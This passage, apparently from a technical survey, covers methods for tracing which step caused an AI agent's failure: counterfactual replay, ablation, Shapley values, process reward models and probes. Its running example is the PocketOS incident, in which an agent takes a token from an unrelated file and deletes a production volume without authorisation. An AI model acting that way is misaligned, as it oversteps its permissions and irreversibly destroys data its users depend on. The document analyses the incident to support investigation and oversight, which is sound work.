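How closely restored runs must match the original depends on the claim. They must repeat it exactly if a researcher wants to say that this particular run would have ended differently. If the claim is only that a change makes failure less likely, restored and original runs need only have the same range of outcomes, within a margin fixed in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of this match for DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay, though Shah proposes reporting how often replayed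 actions match.

Their own experiment shows why a match needs testing. They took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Each snapshot had the same hash as the original state, and each restored run started with the original seed. The restored run still diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

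The snapshots did not include the position in the random number sequence, so the restored run started again from the first number. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position too, all 24 states matched the live run. Five copies of the same snapshot had matched one another throughout, so a researcher who compared only the copies would have missed the problem.

In this experiment, the divergence never changed the final result, because the script retried failed tools until they worked. It is unknown how often such divergence would change a conclusion about a step.

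Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the recorded output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised that number to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. When Liu and Lu compared only database changes and test results, the gap between the two settings shrank from 26 runs to 4.

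Reconstructions can match on all three checks and still differ in a way that matters later. In one run, two reconstructions passed every check but held different login tokens. After a logout, one still let an earlier token add a playlist, while the other rejected that token. What a token could do was central to the PocketOS deletion, so a replay of that run would need to test this separately for each token.

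ReplayRCA's check of every recorded result is strong evidence in OpsWorld, where a single data structure holds the whole state. It would be weaker evidence in a company's real systems, which have many kinds of hidden state.

Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model and compared four pairs of replies, none of which matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. An investigator using a hosted model will usually have to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the changed action.

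### Choosing the replacement action

A causal repair score depends on both the step and the action that replaces it, so a step has no single score of its own. At step 2 of the PocketOS run, an investigator could make the agent check what uses the volume, try another credential or copy the data elsewhere, and these replacements could give very different scores.

A replacement written with hindsight can also give the agent information it never had. CausalFlow's prompts for writing corrections included the right answer to the task, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on a set of hard web-research questions but made almost no difference on school maths problems. ReplayRCA limits this kind of help by allowing only one tool call, but that call can still contain the correct refund amount.

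To judge the agent's conduct, the investigator should replace the action with one that a careful agent could have taken given the information available at that step. They should write down several such actions before seeing any results, then report the score of each. Otherwise, they could keep trying replacements until one made the chosen step look responsible.

### Repair points that are not causes

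Replay can find a step where an intervention prevents the harm even if the agent did nothing wrong there. At step 1 of the PocketOS run, the agent only read an error message. If the replacement action copied the production data to another provider, the data would survive almost every time. Step 1 would then have a high causal repair, even though reading the message wasn't the mistake.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit. In their example, an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or making it refund the right amount repairs the run, and ReplayRCA accepts either answer. This is reasonable if the goal is to prevent the loss, but finding where the failure began takes more than the score.

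Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in errors that a language model had judged not decisive. In one system, correcting these errors rescued 46.2 percentage points more of the failed runs than replaying the runs unchanged. The model may have underestimated how much some of these errors mattered. But the corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some may have improved the agents' work beyond fixing the error.

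Replay can also miss a real cause, as the but-for test does, when two mistakes were each enough to cause the failure. Correcting either one alone then gives a causal repair of zero. Canale and Soulis suggest that several independent mistakes explain some of the failures that no model repaired.

### Effects outside the agent's computer

To replay the PocketOS run safely, an investigator would need a stand-in for Railway's API that behaves as the real one did on 24 April 2026. A stand-in based on the current API would include the 48-hour delay, so the data would survive every replay. ReplayRCA avoids this problem by using a simulation, and Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

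Even harmless calls to outside services can change a result. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered the agent's request in the original run but refused it during the replay because it had received too many requests. Using recorded replies solves this only while the agent makes the same requests, and a changed action often leads to new ones.

Other people's responses are harder still to recreate. The most natural replacement at step 2 would be to tell Crane about the credential problem and ask what to do, but someone would then have to write Crane's reply. A reply that forbids deletion would save the data almost every time, regardless of the agent's own tendencies. The investigator could try several plausible replies and report how much the result depends on them, but could not establish what Crane would have written. This problem does not arise in ReplayRCA, because the agents'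 instructions state that nobody will answer questions.

The original model may also be unavailable, as it was for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Two-thirds of ReplayRCA's failures came from models with public weights, which anyone can keep and run later.

A different model is a poor substitute for the original, because replay measures the tendencies of the agent that made the mistake. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a more capable agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts, it produced only three repeatable failures, and in placebo replays it succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time. If an investigator replayed the PocketOS run with a newer model that never chose to delete anything, the result would not help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did.

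### Cost

Testing every step quickly becomes expensive. Continuing from step t of a run with T steps takes roughly T − t further steps. With k replays of each kind from every step, the total is about:

2k × T²/2 = kT² further steps

For a 66-step run with five continuations of each kind, that is nearly 22,000 steps. Two such runs would take more steps than all the continuations in the ReplayRCA study, which used 822 million input tokens. With 50 continuations of each kind, a single run would take about 218,000 steps.

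Investigators therefore have to choose which steps to test. DoVer and ReplayRCA have language models read the record and propose a few candidates. Replaying the run can then show that a proposed step was not responsible, but if the models never proposed the responsible step, the replays will not find it.

A test that needs less computation stops after one decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the earlier part of a run fixed, change what the model reads at one point, and compare only its next actions. For PocketOS, this could show whether the agent would still have chosen to delete the volume if it had known that production used the volume. It would not show whether the data would have survived, because the agent could still have reversed its choice before sending the call.

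## Removing parts of the run and dividing the credit

Replaying a run with a different action shows what the agent's choice led to, but not why the agent made that choice. To find out, an investigator can remove or edit something the agent saw, such as a message, a tool result, a stored memory or another agent's report, and then let the agent decide for itself. This is step ablation. If h is the recorded history and h′ the edited one, the effect of the edited part is:

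effect = P(harm | h) − P(harm | h′)

As in counterfactual replay, both probabilities come from repeated continuations of the same restored state.

At step 4 of the PocketOS run, the agent took a token from an unrelated file. A replacement would force the agent to do something else, while an ablation would blank out the token in the text it had read and let it carry on. If the agent usually gave up after the ablation, then seeing the token contributed to the outcome. If it usually looked for another token, then its plan to delete was what kept it going.

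Deleting text shortens the history and may leave a reply to a message that no longer exists. If the agent then behaves differently, the investigator can't tell whether the missing content, the shorter history or the unmatched reply caused the change.

### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit that support different conclusions: repairing the history, changing a source, substituting filler of equal length, and planting an error.

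In a repaired history, the investigator corrects an error and leaves the rest unchanged. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Errors Become Memories* with a chatbot that stores notes on its conversations. They put a false statement into the chatbot's third reply. The error could spread through the stored memory or through the user's next question, which another model wrote in response to the false reply. Three turns later, they repaired one route or both, then asked the chatbot directly about the fact. Repairing the conversation removed 27.5 per cent of the remaining error, repairing the memory 70.2 per cent, and repairing both 98.3 per cent.

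Changing the source of a passage means keeping its words but changing who appears to have written them. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96", and presented them as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 settings, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of the increase came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, whatever the label. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

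Replacing part of a history with filler of equal length separates the effect of its content from the effect of its length. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents played repeated games in which they could cooperate or exploit each other, and many cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. The researchers then replaced 78 of 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which everyone had cooperated. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that one model's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent. The number of rounds stayed the same, so the content mattered. But this filler was not neutral, because seeing so much cooperation may itself encourage cooperation. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the betrayals would have been enough.

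Experimenters can also do the reverse of a repair and plant an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then scored only the addition at turn 100, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so length alone could not explain the drop. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

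For some models, an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely even if no later step uses its content. Tracing information from step to step in the record would miss that link.

### A repaired history in a damaged world

Editing the history does not undo what the agent did. Suppose an investigator removes the delete call from the PocketOS agent's history after step 5 and lets the agent continue. The volume is still gone. The agent now finds data missing for no apparent reason, and may suspect an outage or a break-in. Its behaviour is then a poor guide both to the real run and to a run in which nobody deleted anything. Step 4 has the same problem, because a token blanked out of the history is still in the file, where the agent can read it again.

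Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such an edit can measure only the direct effect of what the agent sees, while the world stays as the error left it. To measure the error's total effect, the investigator has to go back to before the error or repair both the history and the world.

A faulty step can do more damage through its changes to the world than through what it leaves in the agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started from correct versions of the earlier fixes, and 36.5 per cent when they started from the code the earlier work had left. Repairing only the history would leave the faulty code in place.

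### When two steps work together

Removing one part at a time gives sensible answers if each part has a separate effect. This was nearly true in the chatbot experiment, since the separate reductions of 27.5 and 70.2 per cent add up to 97.7 per cent, close to the 98.3 per cent reduction from repairing both.

Steps 2 and 4 of the PocketOS run are less independent, because the agent needed both a plan to delete and a token. Suppose an investigator keeps one or both steps as recorded and lets the agent decide everything else again. The probabilities below are invented.

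| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 only | 0.3 |
| 4 only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Releasing step 2 lowers the probability by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Releasing step 4 lowers it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. These reductions add up to 1.4, but releasing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.8. The extra 0.6 comes from the harm that needed both steps, which this method counts twice.

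Removing one step at a time can also give a step too little credit. Each of the two simultaneous delete calls described earlier would have an effect of zero, because the other call would still do the deletion. Xiao and colleagues found a milder overlap when they compared conversations with the error on one route, on both and on neither. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because the second route had little to add once the first had produced the error.

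The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, deals with both cases. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the probability of harm when only the parts in S are as recorded. The share of part i is:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change that part i makes when the investigator adds it to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two steps there are only two orders:

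| Order of restoring the steps | Change from step 2 | Change from step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 4 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 4, then 2 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shares always add up to the total change, which is 0.8 here. The degrees of responsibility described earlier don't, since they would be 1 for both steps in the real run. A share can also be negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to train groups of agents, gives negative values to agents that make the group do worse. It also says that copying another agent's work gets almost no credit, but this is true only when the other agent's work is already there. Averaging over both orders gives two identical delete calls half the credit each.

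### Steps that happen in time

The two orders in the table rank steps 2 and 4 differently. If the investigator restores the steps chronologically, step 4 gets three times as much credit as step 2. Step 2 has the higher average only because the average gives the reverse order equal weight.

The orders describe only how the investigator adds the recorded choices, and step 2 still comes before step 4 in every continuation. The method has difficulty with the row of the first table in which only step 4 is as recorded. The agent looked for a token because it wanted to delete something. If it had decided at step 2 to ask Crane for help, it would probably never have opened the file. The investigator would have to make it take a token it had no use for, and the figure of 0.1 would describe a run that hardly ever happens.

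Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) raise a more general objection in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that a set of agents has no fixed value, because the same agents can produce different results depending on which one acts first and whose output each one reads.

Using only the chronological order would avoid the strange case, but it would give step 4 all of the 0.6 that depends on both steps, just because step 4 came later. The facts of the run don't determine which rule to use, so an investigator should publish the probabilities for each combination along with the averages. Readers can then see how much the ranking depends on the rule.

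### Sampling, and what it costs

Calculating exact shares for n parts requires evaluating 2ⁿ combinations, which is 64 for six parts and more than 10¹⁹ for 66. Researchers therefore estimate the shares by restoring the parts one by one in a random order, noting how much the outcome changes each time, and averaging over many orders. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes using this approach in simulations with thousands of actions.

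Shah uses it in Causal Agent Replay, pairing each random order with its reverse. He avoids the common shortcut of reusing an earlier estimate when the same combination comes up again, which would make the results look more certain than they are. He also avoids another common shortcut, stopping partway through an order once further changes look small, because it could miss a decisive late step. In an artificial model where harm required two steps to go wrong together, he estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. The shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. He has not tested the shares on real agents' failures either.

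The method takes a lot of computation on long runs. For a 66-step run, one pass through one order requires 66 + 65 + … + 1 = 2,211 new decisions, if the run stays the same length. With 100 orders and five continuations of each combination, that is about 1.1 million decisions, about fifty times as many as replaying every step separately with the same number of continuations. The result would still be too rough, because chance variation among the continuations could alone put a margin of about 6 percentage points on each step's share, while a total effect of 80 points spread over 66 steps averages just over 1 point per step.

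Dividing the credit among a few parts chosen in advance is more practical. The four candidate steps in the PocketOS run have only 16 combinations, so running 50 continuations of each would take 800 in total, with no need to sample orders.

Noise did less harm in the field where these methods began. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error from one shared reward, and each needs to know what its own action contributed. "Difference rewards", from around 2001, subtract the reward the group would have received without one agent's contribution:

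D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

A 2018 method called COMA trains a separate network to predict the group's reward. It compares the predicted reward for an agent's action with the average prediction across the actions that agent might have taken, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Researchers later adapted the Shapley value to divide credit among agents and, most recently, applied it to language-model agents, according to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026). During training, errors in the credit estimates average out over many episodes.

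### Single sentences of reasoning

A step may contain pages of reasoning, and the decision may lie in one sentence of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for such sentences in 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems, half of them wrong, by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They restarted the model just before each sentence 100 times and let it write something else. A new sentence often means the same as the old one, so they kept only the continuations that began with a clearly different meaning. If S is the original sentence, then:

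importance of S = D_KL( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], which measures how much one set of probabilities, p, differs from another, q. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the final answers.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea mattered more than sentences that did the calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, counting four digits for each 6, when its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply after that sentence, although it calculated nothing. A method that made the model answer immediately after each sentence missed this effect. In the PocketOS run, the agent similarly made a decision at step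 2 and carried it out at step 5, but results from one small model doing maths may not carry over to agents using tools.

*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. The paper proposes keeping the idea out of all the remaining text and then comparing the answers. Likewise, an investigator who removed "I will delete the volume" from step 2 would have to check that the agent did not reach the same decision at step 3.

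All this requires the full reasoning and a model that can resume in the middle of it. It is also slow, because an average solution had 144 sentences and testing them all takes about 14,400 continuations.

### Estimating influence without rerunning anything

Some methods use only the finished record. Jiang and colleagues have a language model trace each element of the final output back to the messages it drew on. They use these links to work out which sets of agents would have been sufficient to produce the output, then calculate each agent's share of the credit as a Shapley value. Suppose agent B supplies a piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none. When three agents answered medical questions, the method needed 85.7 per cent fewer model calls than testing every combination of agents,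 and its rankings correlated at 0.814 with those from the full test.

The links show which agents' content the output used, but they don't measure how much damage each agent's failure would have done. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but whose failure mattered a great deal. The missing check in the PocketOS run contributed no text, so this kind of method would give it no share of the credit.

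A single score per step also doesn't show the different things an action depended on. The PocketOS delete call combined a decision from step 2 with a token from step 4. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore have the auditor ask a specific question about the action, such as where an input came from or which policy the action relied on.

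Their method uses small open models with two to four billion parameters, so it needs no access to the model that acted. A small model reads the history and then sees two options, the recorded action and a version without the element in question. If the auditor asks about the token, for example, the second option is to proceed without committing to that token. The method calculates how strongly each word in the history affects the small model's preference between the options. It gives extra weight to words related to the question, and then combines the scores for each step:

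score of a word = sensitivity × exp(relevance to the question / τ)

Here τ is a constant that sets how strongly relevance counts. The calculation takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, compared with 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that remove parts of the history and rescore the action.

The researchers built A³Bench, a test set of 1,396 questions with answers that GPT-5.6 drafted and people checked. On 1,041 of these questions, three small models working together identified the right source 64.5 per cent of the time, with a language model choosing among their top candidates when they disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models asked directly, scored 60.4 per cent. The method was less accurate at finding the decisive error. On Who&When, it identified the exact step in 23.8 per cent of the Captain-Agent runs and 15.5 per cent of the Magentic-One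 runs, well below what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in other tests by simply reading the record.

These scores describe what influences the small model as it reads the record, and the agent may have responded to something else. The method works best for questions whose answers an investigator can then check in the record, such as where a token came from.

### Why credit is not guilt

A Shapley value of 0.5 for step 2 means that keeping the recorded decision, instead of letting the agent decide again, raised the probability of harm by 50 percentage points on average over the two orders. It does not mean that step 2 deserves half the blame, or five-eighths of the blame (the step's share of the total).

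The shares depend on which parts the investigator puts on the list. Suppose Railway's missing delay becomes a third part, and suppose that with a delay someone would always have saved the data, so the probability of harm would be zero. The same formula then gives these results:

| Part | Share with two parts | Share with three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, deciding to delete | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Step 4, taking the token | 0.3 | 0.2 |
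| No delay on deletions | not included | 0.4 |

The agent did the same things in both columns, but its shares fell because the investigator considered another cause. A company that wanted to look less responsible could add parts that belong to others.

The formula also doesn't distinguish proper from improper conduct. If Crane's original request were on the list, it would get a substantial share of the credit, because the agent would not have been running without a task. Yet Crane did nothing wrong by asking for routine work in a staging environment. Taking the token was wrong whatever came of it, but it gets no credit when the plan to delete is absent.

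Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their results do not assign responsibility to individuals, and should support rather than replace human judgement in serious cases. The same limit applies to Shapley values. They can help an engineer decide which change would lower the risk most, but judging conduct also requires a standard of duty.

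## Scoring every step with process reward models

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a checker rewards each attempt, and the training software makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually comes only at the end, so developers have to decide how much credit each earlier step deserves. This is called the credit-assignment problem. Some solutions produce a model that scores every step, and an investigator could use these scores to look for the step where a run went wrong, without rerunning anything.

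### One reward for many steps

The simplest training methods give every step in a run the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem and cites a coding setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per run. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Training can tolerate some of this because these errors partly cancel over many runs, but they can't cancel for an investigator who has only one run to examine.

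An outcome reward model reads a whole run and predicts whether the agent did what the user asked, while a process reward model scores each step. Early process reward models graded the steps in solutions to mathematics problems. For OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled the steps of solutions written by a model. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of that dataset as 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions.

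*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the step's value is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

V_t = successful continuations after step t / all continuations after step t

A process reward model then learns to predict these values from the text, so it can score a new run without sampling continuations. A cruder form of sampling gives a step the full score if any continuation succeeds, which is lenient in the same way as CausalFlow's test for repairs.

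The change in value from one step to the next, V_t − V_{t−1}, measures what the step did to the run's prospects. Here is an invented series for a coding agent that fails to fix a bug:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | |
| 1. Opens the right file | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 2. Reads the function | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| 3. Blames the wrong line | 0.30 | −0.42 |
| 4. Edits that line | 0.26 | −0.04 |
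| 5. Misreads a failed test | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| 6. Submits the fix | 0 | −0.12 |

The score drops most at step 3, so that is the suspected responsible step. The edit at step 4 was also wrong, but it hardly changed the agent's chances of success, which were already poor.

The step with the largest drop may not be the earliest decisive error. If step 3 had lowered the chance only to 0.50 and step 5 had lowered it to 0.05, the rule would select step 5, even if correcting step 3 would also have saved the run. Small drops may also be noise. With 20 continuations after each step, the estimates for two neighbouring steps can differ by about 0.30 by chance.

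### Scoring tool use

In mathematics a step is usually right or wrong, but an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often press "back" and lose nothing. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each action on "promise" and "progress" instead. Promise is the chance of finishing the task after the action, and progress is the change in that chance since the previous action. For example, an agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. A score based on how close the agent is to the right page would drop at that step, even though the agent can't post without logging in.

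Xi and colleagues trained the scorer partly on its own later estimates to avoid sampling many continuations for every step. If its estimate fell sharply between two steps, training moved the earlier estimate towards the later one. They then used the scorer to choose among an agent's candidate actions during a run. In a simulated online shop, a small agent reached 76.0 per cent with this scorer and 57.0 per cent with an outcome reward model.

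The advantage may depend on how one uses the scores. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) built their own version of AgentPRM and used it to pick the best of eight finished attempts at each shopping task. The chosen attempts succeeded 33 per cent of the time, against an average of 31 per cent for all attempts. Perfect selection would have achieved 45 per cent.

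The more serious problem for attribution is that a fall in value can come from bad luck. Xi and colleagues' formula for progress assumes that the environment always responds to an action the same way. If a website crashes just after a sensible click, the agent's chances of success fall, and the formula attributes the drop to the click.

Later work tests whether such scorers judge individual tool calls correctly. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives a scorer the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one incorrect, and checks whether it can tell them apart. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs +1 if effective, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if incorrect or harmful. The neutral label covers reasonable attempts that make no progress, such as opening a valid address and finding the page missing. When twenty language models tried to reproduce the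 labels, they tended to give positive ones and had trouble telling exploration from error.

The labels also show why an average score is a poor guide to an agent's conduct. The weakest of the five agents had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects it. In the PocketOS run, steps 2 to 5 would all get −1 because of the decision to delete, so an investigator would need to find the first negative label rather than count them.

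Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps. They could consult labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement, although their final labels matched each model's only 67 to 72 per cent of the time.

### Scores that training leaves behind

Oh and colleagues found a way to score steps without training a scorer. During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. If training makes an action more likely despite that penalty, the action probably tends to earn reward.

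This can be made exact for a model that has reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the trained model takes action a in situation s, and π_ref(a|s) the probability under the reference model. Q(s,a) is the reward to expect after the action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best balance is:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

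Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and writing V(s) for β log Z(s), the value of the situation before the action, gives:

β log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage over what the model could expect in that situation. Oh and colleagues call the left-hand side "progress advantage". If the reference model would take an action 10 per cent of the time and the trained model only 2 per cent, the logarithm is about −1.6, which is a poor score. Unlike the subtraction in AgentPRM, this formula also holds when the environment responds at random.

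They computed such scores for every token, combined them into one score per step, and named the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. Who&When contains 184 failed runs, and on the Magentic-One half this method roughly matched AgenTracer, which was trained specifically for this task. AgenTracer finds the marked step in only about a fifth of those runs, so matching it is a modest result.

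The agents in those runs used GPT-4o, but the scores came from small open models. The scores therefore reflect what the small models learned in training, which may differ from what drove GPT-4o's actions. Oh and colleagues also chose how to combine token scores separately for each application, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. To apply the method to the model that acted in the PocketOS run, an investigator would need both the released Claude Opus 4.6 and a version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely publish.

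### Small detectors for the decisive error

Other researchers skip the estimate of progress and build a detector for the decisive error itself.

**StepFinder** turns the text of each step into a list of numbers and passes the sequence to a small neural network that reads it in both directions. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, trained it on about 4,200 failed runs that a language model had written, each with a known error. The score also includes a term that falls steadily from the first step to the last:

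b_t = −(t − 1) / (T − 1)

This term favours early steps, since later ones often look worse only because of the first mistake. StepFinder identified the marked step in 29.6 per cent of the Captain-Agent runs and 23.0 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. Its accuracy on the Captain-Agent runs is only a few points better than always choosing the second step. It took about 0.6 seconds per Captain-Agent run, compared with 2.9 seconds for the fastest prompting-based method.

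*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes **SOAP**, a method that learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. SOAP has an open model read each step and records the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading. Most steps are ordinary, even in failed runs, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high error score to a step that fits a selected group of these patterns poorly.

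The step with the highest score is often a late one. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps on attempts to recover, which looked more obviously wrong than the click. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the steps it drew on:

final score of step i = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

The weights come from the model's attention, which determines how strongly it uses each earlier piece of text. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correction raised accuracy on the Captain-Agent runs from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. On the Magentic-One runs, SOAP reached 34.5 per cent. When asked to read the whole record and name the step, the same model scored 17.5 and 11.5 per cent respectively.

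SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose a group of patterns, and the choice matters a lot. Before the attention correction, using all the patterns gave 12.2 per cent on the Captain-Agent runs. They also retested StepFinder with Qwen3.5-9B supplying its input and got only 15.9 and 13.3 per cent. The different input may explain the drop, but a detector that loses that much after such a change is hard to rely on for a new kind of agent.

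**Error Trace Regression** estimates at each step the probability that the run is already bound to fail, based on the step's position and how unusual it looks compared with healthy runs. *Error Trace Regression* reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for the root-cause step on three agent benchmarks, against 0.47 for a method based on the probability the model assigned to each step. Sensitivity is the share of true root causes that a method flags. It doesn't measure how many other steps the method wrongly flags, so 0.81 is not comparable with the step accuracies above.

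### What a model's activations contain

A language model that names the wrong step may still have information about the right one. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), using seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations (its internal numbers) at the end of every step. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to pick out the mistaken step.

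The probes found the responsible step in 36.5 to 47.6 per cent of the Captain-Agent test runs and 17.9 to 28.6 per cent of the Magentic-One test runs, depending on the model. When Qwen 7B was asked in three different ways, it found the step in at most 14.3 per cent of the Captain-Agent runs, while a probe of its activations found it in 47.6 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the information the models encode and the answers they produce. But part of the gap arises because the probes were trained on labelled examples that the models didn't have when they answered. A second experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. They identified the parts of a model that attended most to the mistaken step, then fed the step those parts picked out into the parts that write the answer. Qwen 7B's own answers improved from 14.3 to 30.2 per cent. The method needed some labels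 to find the right parts, but none for the run being analysed.

Jin and colleagues found that hidden states separate the root-cause step poorly from the others, which seems to contradict this. But they compared steps using all the numbers from a model's last layer, and by that measure the faulty step closely resembles its neighbours. A probe can ignore most of those numbers and use the few that differ. When they trained a representation from several layers to separate the root-cause step, it beat the best earlier method they tested by 5.7 points on the Captain-Agent runs and 9.2 on the Magentic-One runs.

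The table compares these detectors with large models that simply read the record.

| Method | Captain-Agent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position | 26.0% | 12.1% |
| StepFinder, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| StepFinder, tested by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Linear probes, best model on each half | 47.6% | 28.6% |
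| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked by Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked by Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |

SOAP and the probes were each tested on about half the runs. That held-out half includes fewer than 30 Magentic-One runs, so a single run changes the score on them by more than three percentage points. The small detectors cost much less per run than large models and now do about as well on this benchmark, but there is no good evidence that they do better.

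### When a harmful step is progress

A process reward model for agents estimates how likely the agent is to finish its task. If the harm is something other than failing the task, the same step can improve the agent's chances and cause the harm. The PocketOS agent's credential didn't work, but the token it found did. Suppose a scorer estimated both the chance of completing the staging task and the chance that the production data would survive. The values here are invented.

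| Step | Task completed | Change | Data survive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the error | 0.40 | | 0.90 | |
| 2. Decides to delete | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 3. Searches for a token | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 4. Takes the token | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 5. Sends the delete call | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |

Taking the token is the best step in the run for the task but the second worst for the data. An ordinary process reward measures only progress on the task, so a search for its largest drop would find no drop in this run.

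Any outcome can mathematically count as success, so a developer could train a scorer on whether data survives. But the developer would have to anticipate data loss and every other harm worth scoring. After an incident, the harm is known, and an investigator who can run continuations can measure the step's effect directly, without a learned score.

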